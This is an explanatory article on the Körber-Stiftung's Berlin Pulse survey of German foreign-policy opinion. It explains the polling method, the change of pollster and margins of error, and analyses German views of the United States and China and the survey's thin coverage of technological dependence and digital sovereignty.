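# The Berlin Pulse: the Körber-Stiftung's survey of German opinion on the United States, China and technology

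## What is The Berlin Pulse, and how is its survey made?

The Berlin Pulse is an annual publication on German foreign policy by the Körber-Stiftung, a non-profit foundation in Hamburg. Each edition combines a representative poll of the German public with essays and interviews by politicians, officials and experts, most of them from outside Germany. The series began in 2017. Its tenth edition, "Germany Hedging?", came out on 24 November 2026 and covers a poll from September of that year. (Hedging, in foreign policy, means keeping ties with rival powers open instead of committing to one of them.)

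The industrialist Kurt A. Körber founded the Körber-Stiftung in 1959. It organises its own projects and events and has an office on Pariser Platz in Berlin. Its foreign-policy work is aimed at decision-makers, civil society and younger people on their way to leadership positions. It also hosts the Berlin Forum, a yearly conference where Olaf Scholz and Ursula von der Leyen have spoken. The main Berlin Pulse publication is in English, while the press release and detailed tables are in German.

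### Poll figures beside essays

Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2025/2026* (2025), for example, has sixteen pages of poll results in the middle, with four interviews and nine essays around them. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, talks about Sudan and Gaza. Katarina Barley, a vice-president of the European Parliament, talks about the far right and Donald Trump. Sumantra Maitra, a conservative scholar at the Center for Renewing America, writes on what Washington should want from Europe. One or two poll figures appear in large type beside most of these texts.

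According to Körber-Stiftung's *Transatlantische Beziehungen* (2025), the press release for that edition, the pairing is meant to compare what Germans think with what experts elsewhere expect of Germany. Sometimes this works very well, showing a conflict between American wishes and German reluctance that neither half would show alone. Maitra wants the United States to step back and Germany to take the lead in conventional deterrence in Europe, but in the same edition 61 percent of Germans reject a military leadership role for their country.

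The contributors give their own views and do not interpret the poll. The foundation's staff interviewed Türk on 1 September 2025 and Barley on 14 September, before the pollsters had called anyone, though staff updated the Barley interview in October. The contributors' views also differ. Ebtesam Al-Ketbi, who heads a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, blames Israel's war in Gaza for damaging the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Shiri Fein-Grossman of the Israel-Africa Relations Institute urges Germany to stand up for Israel's right to defend itself.

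The large-type figures need some care because the editors choose them. An essay by Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and science journalist, calls for more development aid and climate funding. Printed next to it is the share of Germans who want their country to engage more strongly in international crises, 48 percent. This is weak evidence of support for more funding, because when Forsa, the polling institute, asked those 48 percent what kind of engagement they had in mind, only 7 percent said financial, while 72 percent said diplomatic and 17 percent military. These follow-up percentages apply only to that group, so the 72 percent who chose diplomacy are about a third of all respondents.

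### From a telephone call to a percentage

Forsa conducted the German poll for the 2025/26 edition between 15 and 26 September 2025, interviewing 1,503 people. It also conducted the 2026 poll, surveying around 1,500 eligible voters in September, according to *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026), a report by Germany's international broadcaster, DW. *В ФРГ возросло число противников помощи Украине* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian translation of an article in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, gives the exact number as 1,501.

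The Berlin Pulse survey covers eligible voters, meaning people aged 18 and over who may vote in Germany. Only German citizens can vote in federal elections, so the poll leaves out the millions of non-citizen adults living in the country.

The institute draws a random sample from this population, so respondents cannot sign themselves up. Some people have only a mobile and others answer only their landline, so Kantar Public, which did the foundation's polling before Forsa, sampled both kinds of number. For a special poll in March 2022, it took 80 percent of its sample from landlines and 20 percent from mobiles, according to the table volume, Körber-Stiftung's *Berlin Pulse Spezial* (2022). The short method note for 2025 gives no such split.

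The interviews are computer-assisted. An interviewer reads each question from a screen and types in the answer. The software then picks the next question, so only people who favour more engagement are asked what kind. Interviewers usually offer two or three answers, and record "neither" only if somebody says it unprompted.

The pollster then weights the responses, because some groups are harder to reach than others and the raw sample never quite matches the electorate. Suppose people under 35 make up 22 percent of eligible voters but only 18 percent of respondents. Each of them then counts as 22/18, or about 1.2 people, and members of overrepresented groups count as less than one. Kantar Public weighted its 2022 results in this way by social and demographic characteristics.

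The questionnaire combines recurring questions with new ones. Every year the foundation asks which country is Germany's most important partner and whether Germany should do more or less in international crises, so the answers can be compared over time. Other questions concern current events, and those asked only once cannot show whether opinion is changing. In 2025 the survey asked whether Germany should make up for American cuts to United Nations funding, and in 2026 it asked whether the German army should become Europe's strongest conventional force by 2039.

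Small changes in wording can make results from different years incomparable. In the regular poll, respondents choose whether Germany should engage *more strongly* in future or hold back, according to the German text in Körber-Stiftung's *Umfrage The Berlin Pulse 2025 / 2026* (2025). In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Kantar Public first told people that the war was a turning point for German foreign policy and then asked whether Germany should *continue* to engage. In that poll, 67 percent favoured engagement and 29 percent restraint. No regular poll up to 2025 has found support for engagement near that level. When 46 percent favoured more engagement in September 2024, Körber-Stiftung (2024) called it the highest figure since 2017, so the foundation evidently does not count the 67 percent as part of the series.

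The full tables are the best source for any single number, because the foundation's own texts occasionally contain errors. For example, the foreword to the 2025/26 edition gives 35 percent as the share who believe Germany has a special responsibility towards Israel, while the chart and the press release give 38 percent.

### The change of pollster

Kantar Public ran the 2022 and 2023 polls, and ran the September 2024 poll after changing its name to Verian. Forsa took over in 2025, so the only change of pollster over these years came between the 2024 and 2025 polls.

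The switch to Forsa could disturb the series. Two institutes that ask the same question in the same week may still get slightly different answers, because they differ in their mix of landlines and mobiles, their weighting, or how long their interviewers are trained to wait before accepting a "don't know". Pollsters call this a house effect. Forsa's first poll was also the first after Trump's return to the White House, so a shift in its results could come from the new pollster, the new president or both.

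The change of pollster probably matters little for the large shifts between 2024 and 2025. The share of Germans who called relations with the United States good fell from 74 to 27 percent, too large a drop for a house effect to explain. Results were mostly stable where opinion had less reason to change. Support for military aid to Ukraine went from 57 to 59 percent, and the share naming Ukraine among the greatest challenges for German foreign policy was 45 percent in both years. A house effect could still have cancelled out a real change, so a shift of three or four points between 2024 and 2025 is less reliable than the same shift between 2025 and 2026, when Forsa did both polls.

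MIA's *Survey*, a news agency report from the time, mentions an additional poll for the 2024 edition, conducted on 7 and 8 November 2024, after the US election and the collapse of Germany's governing coalition. Figures from that edition may therefore date from before or after these events.

### How big a change is a real change?

Because Forsa asks 1,503 people and not the whole electorate, chance alone would make its results wobble from one sample to the next. The margin of error describes the size of that wobble. For a share p and a sample of n people, the usual 95 percent margin is

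1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 50 percent, where the margin is widest, and n at 1,503, the formula gives 2.5 percentage points, the same figure as in the edition. If Forsa repeated the poll many times in the same week, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 2.5 points of the true share.

But newspapers mostly write about changes between polls, and each poll has its own margin of error. The margin for a change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, √(2.53² + 2.53²), or about 3.6 points. A shift between two polls with this sample size has to be larger than that before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

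The question about restraint and engagement makes a good test.

| Poll | Institute | Engage more strongly | Exercise more restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Verian | 46% | 44% |
| September 2025 | Forsa | 48% | 43% |
| September 2026 | Forsa | 40% | 48% |

Support for restraint fell by one point between 2024 and 2025. This is well within the 3.6-point margin of error, so it isn't evidence that Germans were becoming bolder. Support then rose by five points between 2025 and 2026, which exceeds the margin, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the rise.

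Weighting and rounding both make the rise from 43 to 48 less certain. When some respondents count for more than others, the sample behaves like a smaller one, and the edition's 2.5-point margin of error is what the simple formula gives without allowing for this. If weighting inflated the variance by 30 percent, a plausible amount for a telephone poll, the margin for a change would grow from 3.6 to about 4.1 points. Because the figures are rounded, the actual rise could be from 43.4 to 47.6, which is only 4.2 points and barely above that larger margin.

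The fall in support for engagement, from 48 to 40 percent, is much more likely to be real, because eight points is about twice even the wider margin of error. It is also larger than the gain for restraint, because the share of people who chose neither side or gave no answer grew from 9 to 12 percent. The firmest reading of the 2026 result is therefore that support for engagement fell and not all of it moved to restraint.

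The margin of error is much larger for subgroups of the sample. In the March 2022 poll, 211 of the 1,020 respondents lived in eastern Germany, so the margin for easterners alone was nearly seven points. In 2025, 52 percent of easterners and 42 percent of westerners wanted more restraint. If easterners again made up about a fifth of the sample, the margin for the gap between the two groups is a little over six points, which is smaller than the ten-point gap found but would be larger than a gap of five.

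### The American half

Since 2017 the foundation has worked with the Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington that polls Americans on some of the same subjects. The partners write the questions together, and each runs the survey in its own country, according to Pew's *German Views of the U.S.-Germany Relationship Turn Sharply Negative* (2025).

Interviewers question Germans by telephone, while Americans read the questions on a screen. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,015 American adults online for Pew between 19 and 26 September, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The respondents belong to a standing panel that Ipsos recruits by drawing postal addresses at random, so this is a random sample, unlike an open web poll.

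Pew also used the telephone until 2021 and went online in 2022. In its *Topline questionnaire* (2023), Pew Research Center advises caution in comparing online and telephone results, because the difference is negligible on some questions and pronounced on others. The share of Americans who called relations with Germany good hardly changed, from 85 percent by telephone in 2021 to 81 percent online in 2022 and 85 percent again in 2023. The results differed much more when Pew asked Americans whether a close relationship with Germany or with Russia mattered more. In the 2021 telephone survey, interviewers accepted "both equally" only if respondents volunteered it, and 5 percent did. The 2023 online survey listed "both equally" as an answer, and 32 percent chose it. Russia had invaded Ukraine in between, so the format is not the only possible cause, but it must account for a good part of the increase.

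The same problem affects comparisons between the two countries. In 2025, 59 percent of Germans and 41 percent of Americans supported military aid to Ukraine, an apparent gap of 18 points. But on the questions about aid to Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel, between 28 and 36 percent of Americans answered "not sure", while no more than 4 percent of Germans said they didn't know. Many of those Americans might have picked a side if an interviewer had been waiting for an answer. The direction of such a gap may well be right, but its size is much less certain. The sampling margin of about four points between the two samples doesn't cover this kind of error.

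### A different survey on the same website

Figures about "Germany" on the foundation's data site can come from a survey of experts instead of a public poll. Körber-Stiftung's *How Germany and other middle powers see a changing world* presents The Berlin Pulse next to the Körber Emerging Middle Powers Initiative, which works with partner institutes to survey foreign-policy experts and decision-makers in Brazil, Germany, India, Indonesia and South Africa. The two are easy to confuse because their charts share a website, some of their subjects overlap, and Kantar Public once ran the expert survey as well. The initiative selected professionals for their knowledge, so the German answers have no margin of error in the sense used above and should be attributed to "German experts" rather than "Germans".

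## How have German views of the United States and China changed?

In September 2026, 21 percent of Germans rated relations with the United States as good, and 83 percent wanted Germany to stay neutral in the rivalry between the United States and China, according to Körber-Stiftung's summary of the 2026/27 edition. In the yearly survey two years earlier, 74 percent had rated relations with the United States as good. Support for neutrality is very high, but the 83 percent figure isn't evidence that it has grown, because the illustrated results for 2025, Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse Survey 2025 / 2026* (2025), contain no question about neutrality between the two powers.

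### How neutral is neutral?

The foundation's summary gives the 83 percent figure without the question's wording or the answer options, and both could make a big difference. Forsa's *Meinungen zur Außenpolitik 2025* (2025), which contains the German tables for the previous year, gives some idea of the possible effect. When interviewers asked whether China's growing influence was negative, positive or neutral, 42 percent chose "neutral". When they asked about engagement or restraint without offering a middle answer, only 7 percent volunteered one. The questions differ in other ways too, but people tend to take a middle position more often when an interviewer reads it out. If the 2026 question offered Washington, Beijing and neutrality, somebody who leaned mildly towards Washington could easily have chosen neutrality instead.

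The word is also vague about what kind of conflict Germany would be neutral in. A respondent might have been thinking of a war over Taiwan, American tariffs on Chinese goods, or only a diplomatic dispute. Someone could consistently want Germany to stay out of a war but side with Washington on trade.

Many Germans who want their country to stay neutral between the United States and China evidently don't want to leave the American alliance. In the same poll, 64 percent called the American military bases in Germany important for national security, according to ИноСМИ. About 35,000 American troops are stationed in the country. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 47 percent must have both favored neutrality and called the bases important, since the two shares, 83 and 64 percent, add up to 147.

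General reluctance to get involved abroad can't fully explain the result either. Even if all of the 60 percent who didn't ask for stronger engagement in 2026 wanted neutrality, the remaining 23 points would have to come from the 40 percent who favour engagement. So more than half of the Germans who want their country to do more in the world don't want it to take sides here.

### Relations with the United States

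The pessimism about relations with the United States that followed Trump's return was mostly mild. In Forsa's 2025 survey, 61 percent of Germans called relations rather bad and 12 percent very bad, while 25 percent called them rather good and 2 percent very good.

The share fell again in 2026, from 27 to 21 percent. This drop is much smaller than the earlier one, but it is about twice the margin of error for a change between shares of this size. The share calling relations bad rose from 73 percent to the 77 percent given in *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic*, Pew's report on the latest joint survey (Lippert, 2026).

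In 2026, more than three quarters of every party's supporters called relations bad, including those of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). A year earlier, the share was 67 percent among supporters of the CDU/CSU, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's conservatives, slightly lower than among other parties' supporters.

But respondents were judging the state of relations, and someone can think relations are bad without wanting to move away from the United States. The AfD's supporters are the best example. In 2025, 70 percent of them called relations bad, but they were the only party's supporters to name the United States more often than France as Germany's most important partner, by 43 to 19 percent. They were also far more likely than others to see the United States as a partner in promoting democracy, at 42 percent compared with 12 percent of Green supporters. Some of them may well blame Berlin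 for the bad relations, though Forsa didn't ask about that.

According to Körber-Stiftung, France replaced the United States in 2025 as the country Germans most often named as their most important partner, by 46 percent to 26 percent. It was the first time in three years that the United States had lost first place. France also led during Trump's first term, so the ranking has shifted with the US president before, and the present distance may not be permanent.

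In 2026 France was still ahead with 40 percent, down six points, while the United States had 24 percent, down two. Of these declines, only the American one is well within sampling error. The French decline counts against the expectation that Germans turn to France when they lose faith in the United States. China rose from 2 to 4 percent, a difference of about thirty people in a sample of 1,500. Russia also had 4 percent, as did the European Union or "Europe", although neither is a country.

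Trust also fell on specific issues. In 2024 and 2025, the pollsters asked Germans whether they saw the United States as a partner on these issues, and Pew asked Americans the same about Germany.

| Sees the other country as a partner in … | Germans, 2024 | Germans, 2025 | Americans, 2024 | Americans, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting free trade | 64% | 21% | 67% | 62% |
| Dealing with the war in Ukraine | 70% | 38% | 59% | 54% |
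| Dealing with the war between Israel and Hamas | 54% | 32% | 46% | 41% |
| Dealing with China | 49% | 31% | 55% | 52% |

The figure for free trade fell most, by 43 points, in the year of a tariff dispute between the United States and the European Union. The figure for dealing with China fell least, by 18 points, though it also started lowest.

A "no" to whether the United States is a partner in dealing with China is hard to interpret. Germans could give this answer because they find Trump too aggressive towards Beijing, or because they expect him to make a deal with Beijing without consulting Europe. The party figures are consistent with this ambiguity. Supporters of the CDU/CSU and the Left party have quite different opinions of China, but 29 percent of CDU/CSU supporters and 36 percent of Left supporters saw the United States as a partner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.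 The difference by age was clearer, at 38 percent of people under 30 and 24 percent of those aged 60 and over.

In 2025, 62 percent of Germans thought their country could not rely on the American nuclear umbrella, the promise to defend Germany with nuclear weapons if necessary, and 35 percent thought it could. Three quarters wanted Germany to seek such protection from France and Britain instead, while 82 percent opposed German nuclear weapons. Many Germans already wanted to depend less on Washington before Trump's second term began. Just after the American election of November 2024, 73 percent said Germany should invest more in European security, according to Körber-Stiftung's *Deutsche wollen mehr in europäische Sicherheit investieren* (2024), but 58 percent opposed Germany taking a leading role in the West if the United States withdrew.

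### The same relationship seen from America

Americans had noticed much less deterioration in relations by 2025. That year, 24 percent of them called relations with Germany bad and 5 percent gave no answer, so about 71 percent called them good, compared with 27 percent of Germans. The difference between online and telephone interviews could hardly explain a gap of more than forty points.

The partnership questions show the same pattern. American trust in Germany fell by three to five points on each of the four issues in the table, which sampling error could just about explain with samples of about a thousand. German trust in the United States fell by 18 to 43 points. On China, the gap between the two publics grew from six points in 2024 to 21 in 2025, almost entirely because German answers changed.

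In 2026 Americans began to follow Germans in taking a darker view of the relationship. Lippert reports that a growing share of Americans call relations bad, and that Democrats are much more negative than Republicans. In Germany, even voters who otherwise agree on very little share the view that relations are poor.

Germany also matters less to Americans than the United States does to Germans. When asked in 2025 to name their country's most important partner, 36 percent of Americans named none, compared with 16 percent of Germans. The online format probably accounts for part of this difference.

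### Views of China

Since 2017, the foundation has asked Germans about China's growing influence. The share who see it as negative fell from 61 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. Sampling error can't explain a fall that large, and the change of pollster probably can't either. The chart in the English edition is headed "Softening stance on China".

Answers to other questions about China moved differently.

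| German respondents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's growing influence is negative | 61% | 50% |
| China is a major threat to Germany's economy | 56% | 59% |
| The United States is a major threat to Germany's economy | 17% | 38% |
| Germany should give Taiwan military support | 31% | 24% |

The share of Germans who see China as a major economic threat rose by three points, which is within the margin of error and is best treated as unchanged. Another 31 percent saw a minor threat in 2025, and 9 percent saw none. Americans were slightly more worried about their own economy, with 66 percent calling China a major threat to it, compared with 67 percent the year before.

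These results are compatible, because someone can regard China's rise as neither good nor bad and still expect Chinese competitors to put German factories out of business. In 2025, for example, only 34 percent of eastern Germans called China's influence negative, compared with 53 percent of westerners, and 15 percent of easterners called it positive. But 52 percent of easterners saw China as a major economic threat, not far below the 60 percent of westerners who did.

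In 2025, 34 percent of Germans were concerned or very concerned about Chinese attempts to sway public opinion in Germany, compared with 54 percent for Russian attempts. Respondents were also asked to name, in their own words, up to three of the greatest challenges for German foreign policy. Relations with Asia, including China, were named by 5 percent, and relations with the United States by 33 percent, up from 10 percent in 2024. So the survey asks many questions about China, but most respondents would not raise the subject themselves.

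The fall in German support for arming Taiwan seems to reflect a growing reluctance to make military commitments outside Europe more than a further softening toward China. Support for military aid to Israel, which has little to do with China, fell by more in the same year, from 25 to 15 percent, while support for aid to Ukraine held steady until 2025. Support among Americans also fell, from 36 to 32 percent for Taiwan and from 30 to 22 percent for Israel.

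### Away from Washington, closer to Beijing, or wary of both?

The best-supported interpretation of these results is a growing distance between Germans and Washington. Ratings of relations, trust on every issue in the series and the view of the United States as an economic partner all fell steeply between 2024 and 2025, and the one rating with a published value for all three years fell again in 2026. The figures don't show whether Germans want to step back from the United States or think that the United States has stepped back from them. The second explanation is more plausible for much of the public, because 64 percent value the American bases, including majorities in eastern Germany (52 percent) and among supporters of the Left (51 percent) and the AfD (57 percent).

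The evidence that Germans have warmed to China is much weaker. The share with a negative view fell by eleven points in 2025, but only 7 percent held a positive view that year. Even if nobody had been positive in 2024, at least four of those points must have gone elsewhere, and the neutral share probably gained nearly all eleven. The move from negative to neutral is a real change, and it might help explain why so many Germans reject taking sides a year later. It is still far from trust, since economic worry about China has not changed and only 4 percent name it as the most important partner.

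The economic answers best fit a wariness of both powers. In 2024 the share of Germans who saw China as a major economic threat was 39 points higher than the share who saw the United States that way. A year later the gap was 21 points, with 59 percent naming China and 38 percent the United States. It narrowed because the share for the United States more than doubled while the share for China stayed about the same. However, these totals don't show how many people see both countries as major threats, which could be anywhere from almost nobody to 38 percent of Germans.

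A poor view of relations with the United States does not always go with a favourable view of China. In 2025, only 18 percent of the Left's supporters rated relations with Washington as good, and only 37 percent saw China's influence as negative. Among Green supporters, a similar 20 percent rated relations with Washington as good, but 56 percent saw China's influence as negative. Views also differed by age. Germans under 30 were more positive about relations with the United States than those aged 60 and over, by 35 to 22 percent, and less likely to see it as a major economic threat, by 28 to 41 percent. They were more likely to see China as a major economic threat, by 64 to 53 percent.

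## What does the survey show about technological dependence and digital sovereignty?

The Berlin Pulse shows very little about technological dependence or digital sovereignty. Technological dependence means relying on foreign suppliers for technology that would be hard to replace, such as cloud services, chips, network equipment or AI. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, its firms and its citizens to choose and control the digital technology they use. The illustrated survey for 2025/26 has no question about either. Körber-Stiftung's summary of the 2026/27 edition covers relations with Washington and neutrality but gives no figure on technology.

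Some earlier polls asked about technology, and others about economic dependence on China. These are the most relevant questions from 2020 to 2025, slightly shortened.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Bring production of critical infrastructure and essential goods back to Germany, even if costs may rise? | 85% yes, 11% no |
| September 2020 | Stop non-democratic states from providing critical infrastructure in Germany? | 51% yes, 42% no |
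| September 2021 | Do more to limit the power of large technology firms? | 76% yes, 21% no |
| September 2021 | Will Europe be able to compete with China and the United States in technology and digitalisation? | 63% yes, 35% no |
| September 2023 | Should German companies depend less on China, even at an economic loss? | 60% yes, 37% no |
| 2024 | More economic independence from China, even with losses and job cuts? | 60% in favour |
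| September 2025 | How does Europe assert its economic interests towards the United States? | 73% too cautiously, 19% just right, 5% too aggressively |

Only the two questions about dependence on China are similar enough to compare over time. The others show opinion at a single point in time, and the ones about technology are at least five years old.

### Critical infrastructure and 5G

In 2020 German politicians were arguing about whether the Chinese company Huawei should help build the country's 5G mobile networks. Körber-Stiftung's *Involvement or Restraint?* (2020) reports that 51 percent of the 1,005 people polled by telephone that September wanted Germany to keep non-democratic states from providing critical infrastructure on its territory. The question gave telecommunications technology and energy supply as examples but did not mention Huawei or China. The term "5G" appears on the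 same pages of the report, but respondents did not see it.

The two examples make the result hard to interpret. One person might have said yes thinking of Chinese antennas and another thinking of Russian gas, and someone who wanted to ban the antennas but keep the gas could not say so. The question was also about states, while Huawei describes itself as a private company. The nine-point lead for exclusion is larger than the sampling error, which is about six points for the gap between two answers in a poll of this size. But 51 percent is too close to half to show that a majority of voters held this view.

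A policy brief by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, uses a late-2020 poll that was better suited to the subject. The poll covered 16,500 people across Europe, 1,500 in each country. The brief describes Germany as an outlier because it remained comparatively open to Chinese 5G components, and examines whether the German public put economic concerns ahead of political and technical ones. The Körber-Stiftung's question can't distinguish between these concerns.

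Germans who favour neutrality between the United States and China aren't necessarily indifferent to who supplies their country's networks. In the September 2020 poll, 82 percent wanted Germany to stay neutral in a new cold war between the two countries, almost the same share as the 83 percent who chose neutrality in their rivalry in 2026. If every respondent in 2020 answered both this question and the one about critical infrastructure, at least 33 percent wanted Germany to stay neutral and also to keep non-democratic states out of that infrastructure.

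Support for producing at home was much higher a few months earlier. For Körber-Stiftung's *German Worldviews in Times of COVID-19* (2020), Kantar Public interviewed 1,057 people between 3 and 9 April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. In that poll, 85 percent wanted production of critical infrastructure and essential goods to return to Germany despite the risk of higher costs. Many of them were probably thinking of masks and medicines, which were scarce that spring. But 65 percent also said it would be bad if the pandemic reduced globalisation, so at least half of the respondents wanted some production brought home without rejecting foreign trade as such.

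That poll also covered citizens' control over their own data, a part of digital sovereignty that doesn't involve foreign suppliers. Fifty-three percent of respondents opposed letting the government temporarily access personal data to fight the pandemic, while 46 percent were in favor.

### Technology companies and the digital world

The 2021 poll had the most questions about digital policy. In Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse Survey 2021/22* (2021), 76 percent said Germany and the EU should do more to limit the power of large technology firms such as Google and Facebook. Of the questions in the table, this one comes closest to addressing American technology companies.

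But people who want to limit these companies' power may not want to replace them. Someone worried about hate speech on Facebook, low tax bills or Google's hold on advertising might be content for both companies to keep serving Germany under stricter rules. The examples are also consumer services. Cloud computing, where a ministry or a carmaker rents storage and computing power from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, raises different problems, because the customer may be unable to leave quickly if the provider raises prices or a foreign government cuts off access.

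The foundation's press release narrowed the question further, reporting that 76 percent thought the EU should regulate large internet companies more strongly (Körber-Stiftung, 2021). The English chart refers to Germany as well as the EU, and to limiting the companies' power, which could also mean breaking them up or taxing them. The chart is the safer source for what the 76 percent supported.

Sixty-three percent of respondents also expected Europe to be able to compete with China and the United States in innovation and digitalisation, while 35 percent did not. The poll took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show whether Germans think Europe can keep up in AI today. Confidence in Europe's competitiveness is also weak evidence about dependence, because a country can have successful software companies and still buy nearly all its advanced chips abroad.

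Two other questions that year dealt with digital threats. In one, 62 percent of respondents said Germany should answer a cyberattack with offensive countermeasures, known as a "hackback", and 29 percent said it should not. A hackback could involve breaking into the attacker's computers to shut them down or delete stolen data. A majority supported this even though half of the respondents wanted Germany to exercise restraint in international crises. The question didn't cover whose technology Germany should use to defend itself.

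The other question was whether an increasingly digital world is a threat or an opportunity for democracy. In Germany, 51 percent saw an opportunity and 41 percent a threat, compared with 57 and 40 percent in the United States. Both surveys were conducted by telephone that year, so differences between online and telephone answers do not affect the comparison.

### Dependence on China and on the United States

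From 2023 the foundation asked about dependence on China in general. In Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse Survey 2023 / 2024* (2023), 21 percent said German companies should definitely reduce their dependency even if it led to economic loss, 39 percent said "rather yes", 24 percent "rather no" and 13 percent "not at all". The survey had no separate question on technology.

A year later, Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2024/25* (2024) found that 60 percent supported greater economic independence from China even if it meant losses and job cuts in Germany. The share was the same in 2023, when the question did not mention jobs. The match makes a large change in opinion less likely, but because the wording differed, it doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same.

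These questions are better than most in the series because they include a cost, and almost anybody will agree to less dependence if it's free. But they don't specify how large the loss would be, and a respondent who accepts slightly more expensive solar panels may not accept the closure of a local factory. "Dependency on China" also covers both German carmakers that need Chinese customers and manufacturers that need Chinese batteries or rare earths, the metals used in electric motors, and only some of this is technological dependence.

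The comparable questions about the United States were not about technology either. In November 2020, just after Joe Biden's election, 51 percent wanted Germany and Europe to become more independent of the United States, while 45 percent wanted to keep relying on the relationship. In March 2022, 76 percent wanted more independence in security policy, according to Körber-Stiftung's *Special Survey of The Berlin Pulse March 2022* (2022). Almost half gave the reason that German and European security had to be guaranteed even if the Americans withdrew. The same reasoning could apply to software, since a state might want a replacement ready in case an American provider stopped its service, but respondents may not have thought about technology when they answered a question about security policy.

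### What "too cautious" can and cannot mean

In 2025 the Körber-Stiftung asked Germans what they thought of Europe's approach to asserting its economic interests towards the United States. Seventy-three percent called it too cautious, 19 percent just right and 5 percent too aggressive. This is good evidence that most Germans wanted Europe to be firmer with Washington on economic matters.

The poll took place during a tariff dispute, so many respondents were probably thinking of trade in goods, and their answers aren't evidence about cloud services, chips or AI. Those who wanted Europe to be firmer could have had different measures in mind, such as tariffs on American products, a tax on digital platforms or public money for European cloud companies. Someone could support the tariffs but oppose funding the cloud companies. The 19 percent could also include people who think Europe has handled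 the tariff dispute well but want German authorities to stop using American software.

The answers on economic threats have a similar weakness. Germans who see China or the United States as a major economic threat can't be counted as supporters of digital sovereignty, because a country can threaten Germany's economy without Germany depending on it. A Chinese carmaker that undercuts Volkswagen threatens German jobs, but German drivers can easily buy another car. Conversely, a hospital whose patient records run on an American company's servers may have no quick alternative, even if its managers regard that company as an excellent partner.

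A useful question would name the technology and state the drawbacks of changing supplier. For example, it could ask whether public authorities should move their data from American to European cloud providers even if this cost more and some programs worked less well. Many people have probably never considered this, so the survey would also need to make it easy to answer "don't know". Otherwise some respondents would pick whichever side sounded better.

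### Technology in the essays

The essays in Körber-Stiftung's full 2025/26 edition are mainly about wars, alliances and international institutions. None of the thirteen titles mentions technology, but two of the essays deal with it.

Ana Revenco, a Moldovan politician who runs her country's centre against disinformation, writes about pro-Russian content on social media. She argues that exposing false stories after they have spread is not enough, and that governments should put out their own factual accounts first. She proposes a joint structure for Moldova and the EU to monitor foreign manipulation, exchange data quickly and run coordinated campaigns. She is more concerned with the messages and the Russian-coordinated influencers who spread them than with who owns the platforms.

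Solomiia Bobrovska, a member of Ukraine's parliament, describes her country's dependence on German military technology. When German-made equipment breaks down in Ukraine, it often has to go abroad for repair. She wants maintenance and production to move to Ukraine, as the German arms company Rheinmetall has begun to test, because repairs would be faster and cheaper and would create local jobs. The same practical concern about wartime repairs would apply to a German army using American aircraft. Neither essay, however, covers German public opinion.

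The foundation's survey of emerging middle powers can't fill this gap either, because its respondents are experts. For the 2026 report, "Tested, Trusted, Torn?", they named their country's three main foreign-policy priorities. People who negotiate trade agreements or draft export controls have reason to think about chips far more often than most voters do. If German experts rank technology highly, this may be a good guide to future policy, but it doesn't show that the public agrees.

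### What citizens say in other polls

The eupinions surveys of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, another German foundation, are more useful for views on digital services. *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026), published on 30 October, found that 67 percent of people across the EU would use European AI applications, social media and other digital services. The foundation also found broad support for more European control over key technologies and argues that the political debate in Europe is lagging behind.

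The 67 percent is an average for the whole EU, so it can't be quoted as a German figure. Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population. If the poll weights countries by population, support could be 50 percent in Germany and average 71 percent elsewhere, or 80 percent in Germany and average 64 percent elsewhere, and the EU figure would still be 67 percent.

It is also easier to say one would use a European service than to switch to it. People join a social network mainly because their friends are on it, so millions could want a European one and all wait for the others to move first. The 67 percent figure is therefore better evidence of goodwill towards European services than of how many customers they would win.

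In *Europe's Call for Greater Independence*, an earlier and broader eupinions study of independence, Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt (2026) report that nearly three in four Europeans want the EU to "go its own way" after decades of close cooperation with the United States. Europeans also want to depend less on China, even at an economic cost, which fits the German answers of 2023 and 2024. They still see the United States as the EU's top ally, so for many of them going one's own way evidently doesn't mean ending the alliance.

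Forsa also ran a survey on technology in 2026 for the TechnikRadar, a study series by the German engineering academy acatech. acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026) focuses on security, including cyberattacks and vulnerable infrastructure. Forsa questioned 2,009 randomly selected German speakers online, aged 16 and over and living in Germany. The sample could therefore include teenagers and foreign citizens, whom The Berlin Pulse leaves out. Small differences between the two surveys' results on the same subject could come from the online format or these extra groups.

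### What companies report about themselves

Company surveys can go beyond opinions about what Germany should do, because managers can report which foreign products their firms buy and whether the firms could manage without them. Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry's association, reports that 59 percent of German companies doubt the reliability of the United States and that German companies' digital dependence is high. The association published the results on 30 October, a few days before the American midterm elections.

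According to the release's headline, six in ten companies want more reliability from the United States. This is a milder statement than saying they doubt its reliability, because a company might want steadier tariffs from a country it still trusts to keep its cloud services running. Six in ten companies also may not represent 60 percent of the economy, because unless the pollster weights the answers by size, a company with thirty employees counts as much as one with thirty thousand.

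Companies can distrust a supplier and still depend on it because switching is slow and expensive. A firm that has built its software around one cloud provider's tools may have to rewrite programs, move its data and retrain staff to leave. Public support for European alternatives does little to make switching faster or cheaper, though it could make it easier for a government to subsidise the move. The eupinions and Bitkom results are compatible because people can want European services while their employers still rely on foreign ones.

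## How are the results used in German debate, and do the claims hold?

News reports account for most public use of The Berlin Pulse, and in November 2026 they focused mainly on military aid to Ukraine. They gave China little space and did not mention technology in their headlines or opening lines. The reports mostly gave the numbers correctly. Writers made mistakes when they summarised a question more loosely than Forsa had worded it, or drew conclusions about policy from a question about something else.

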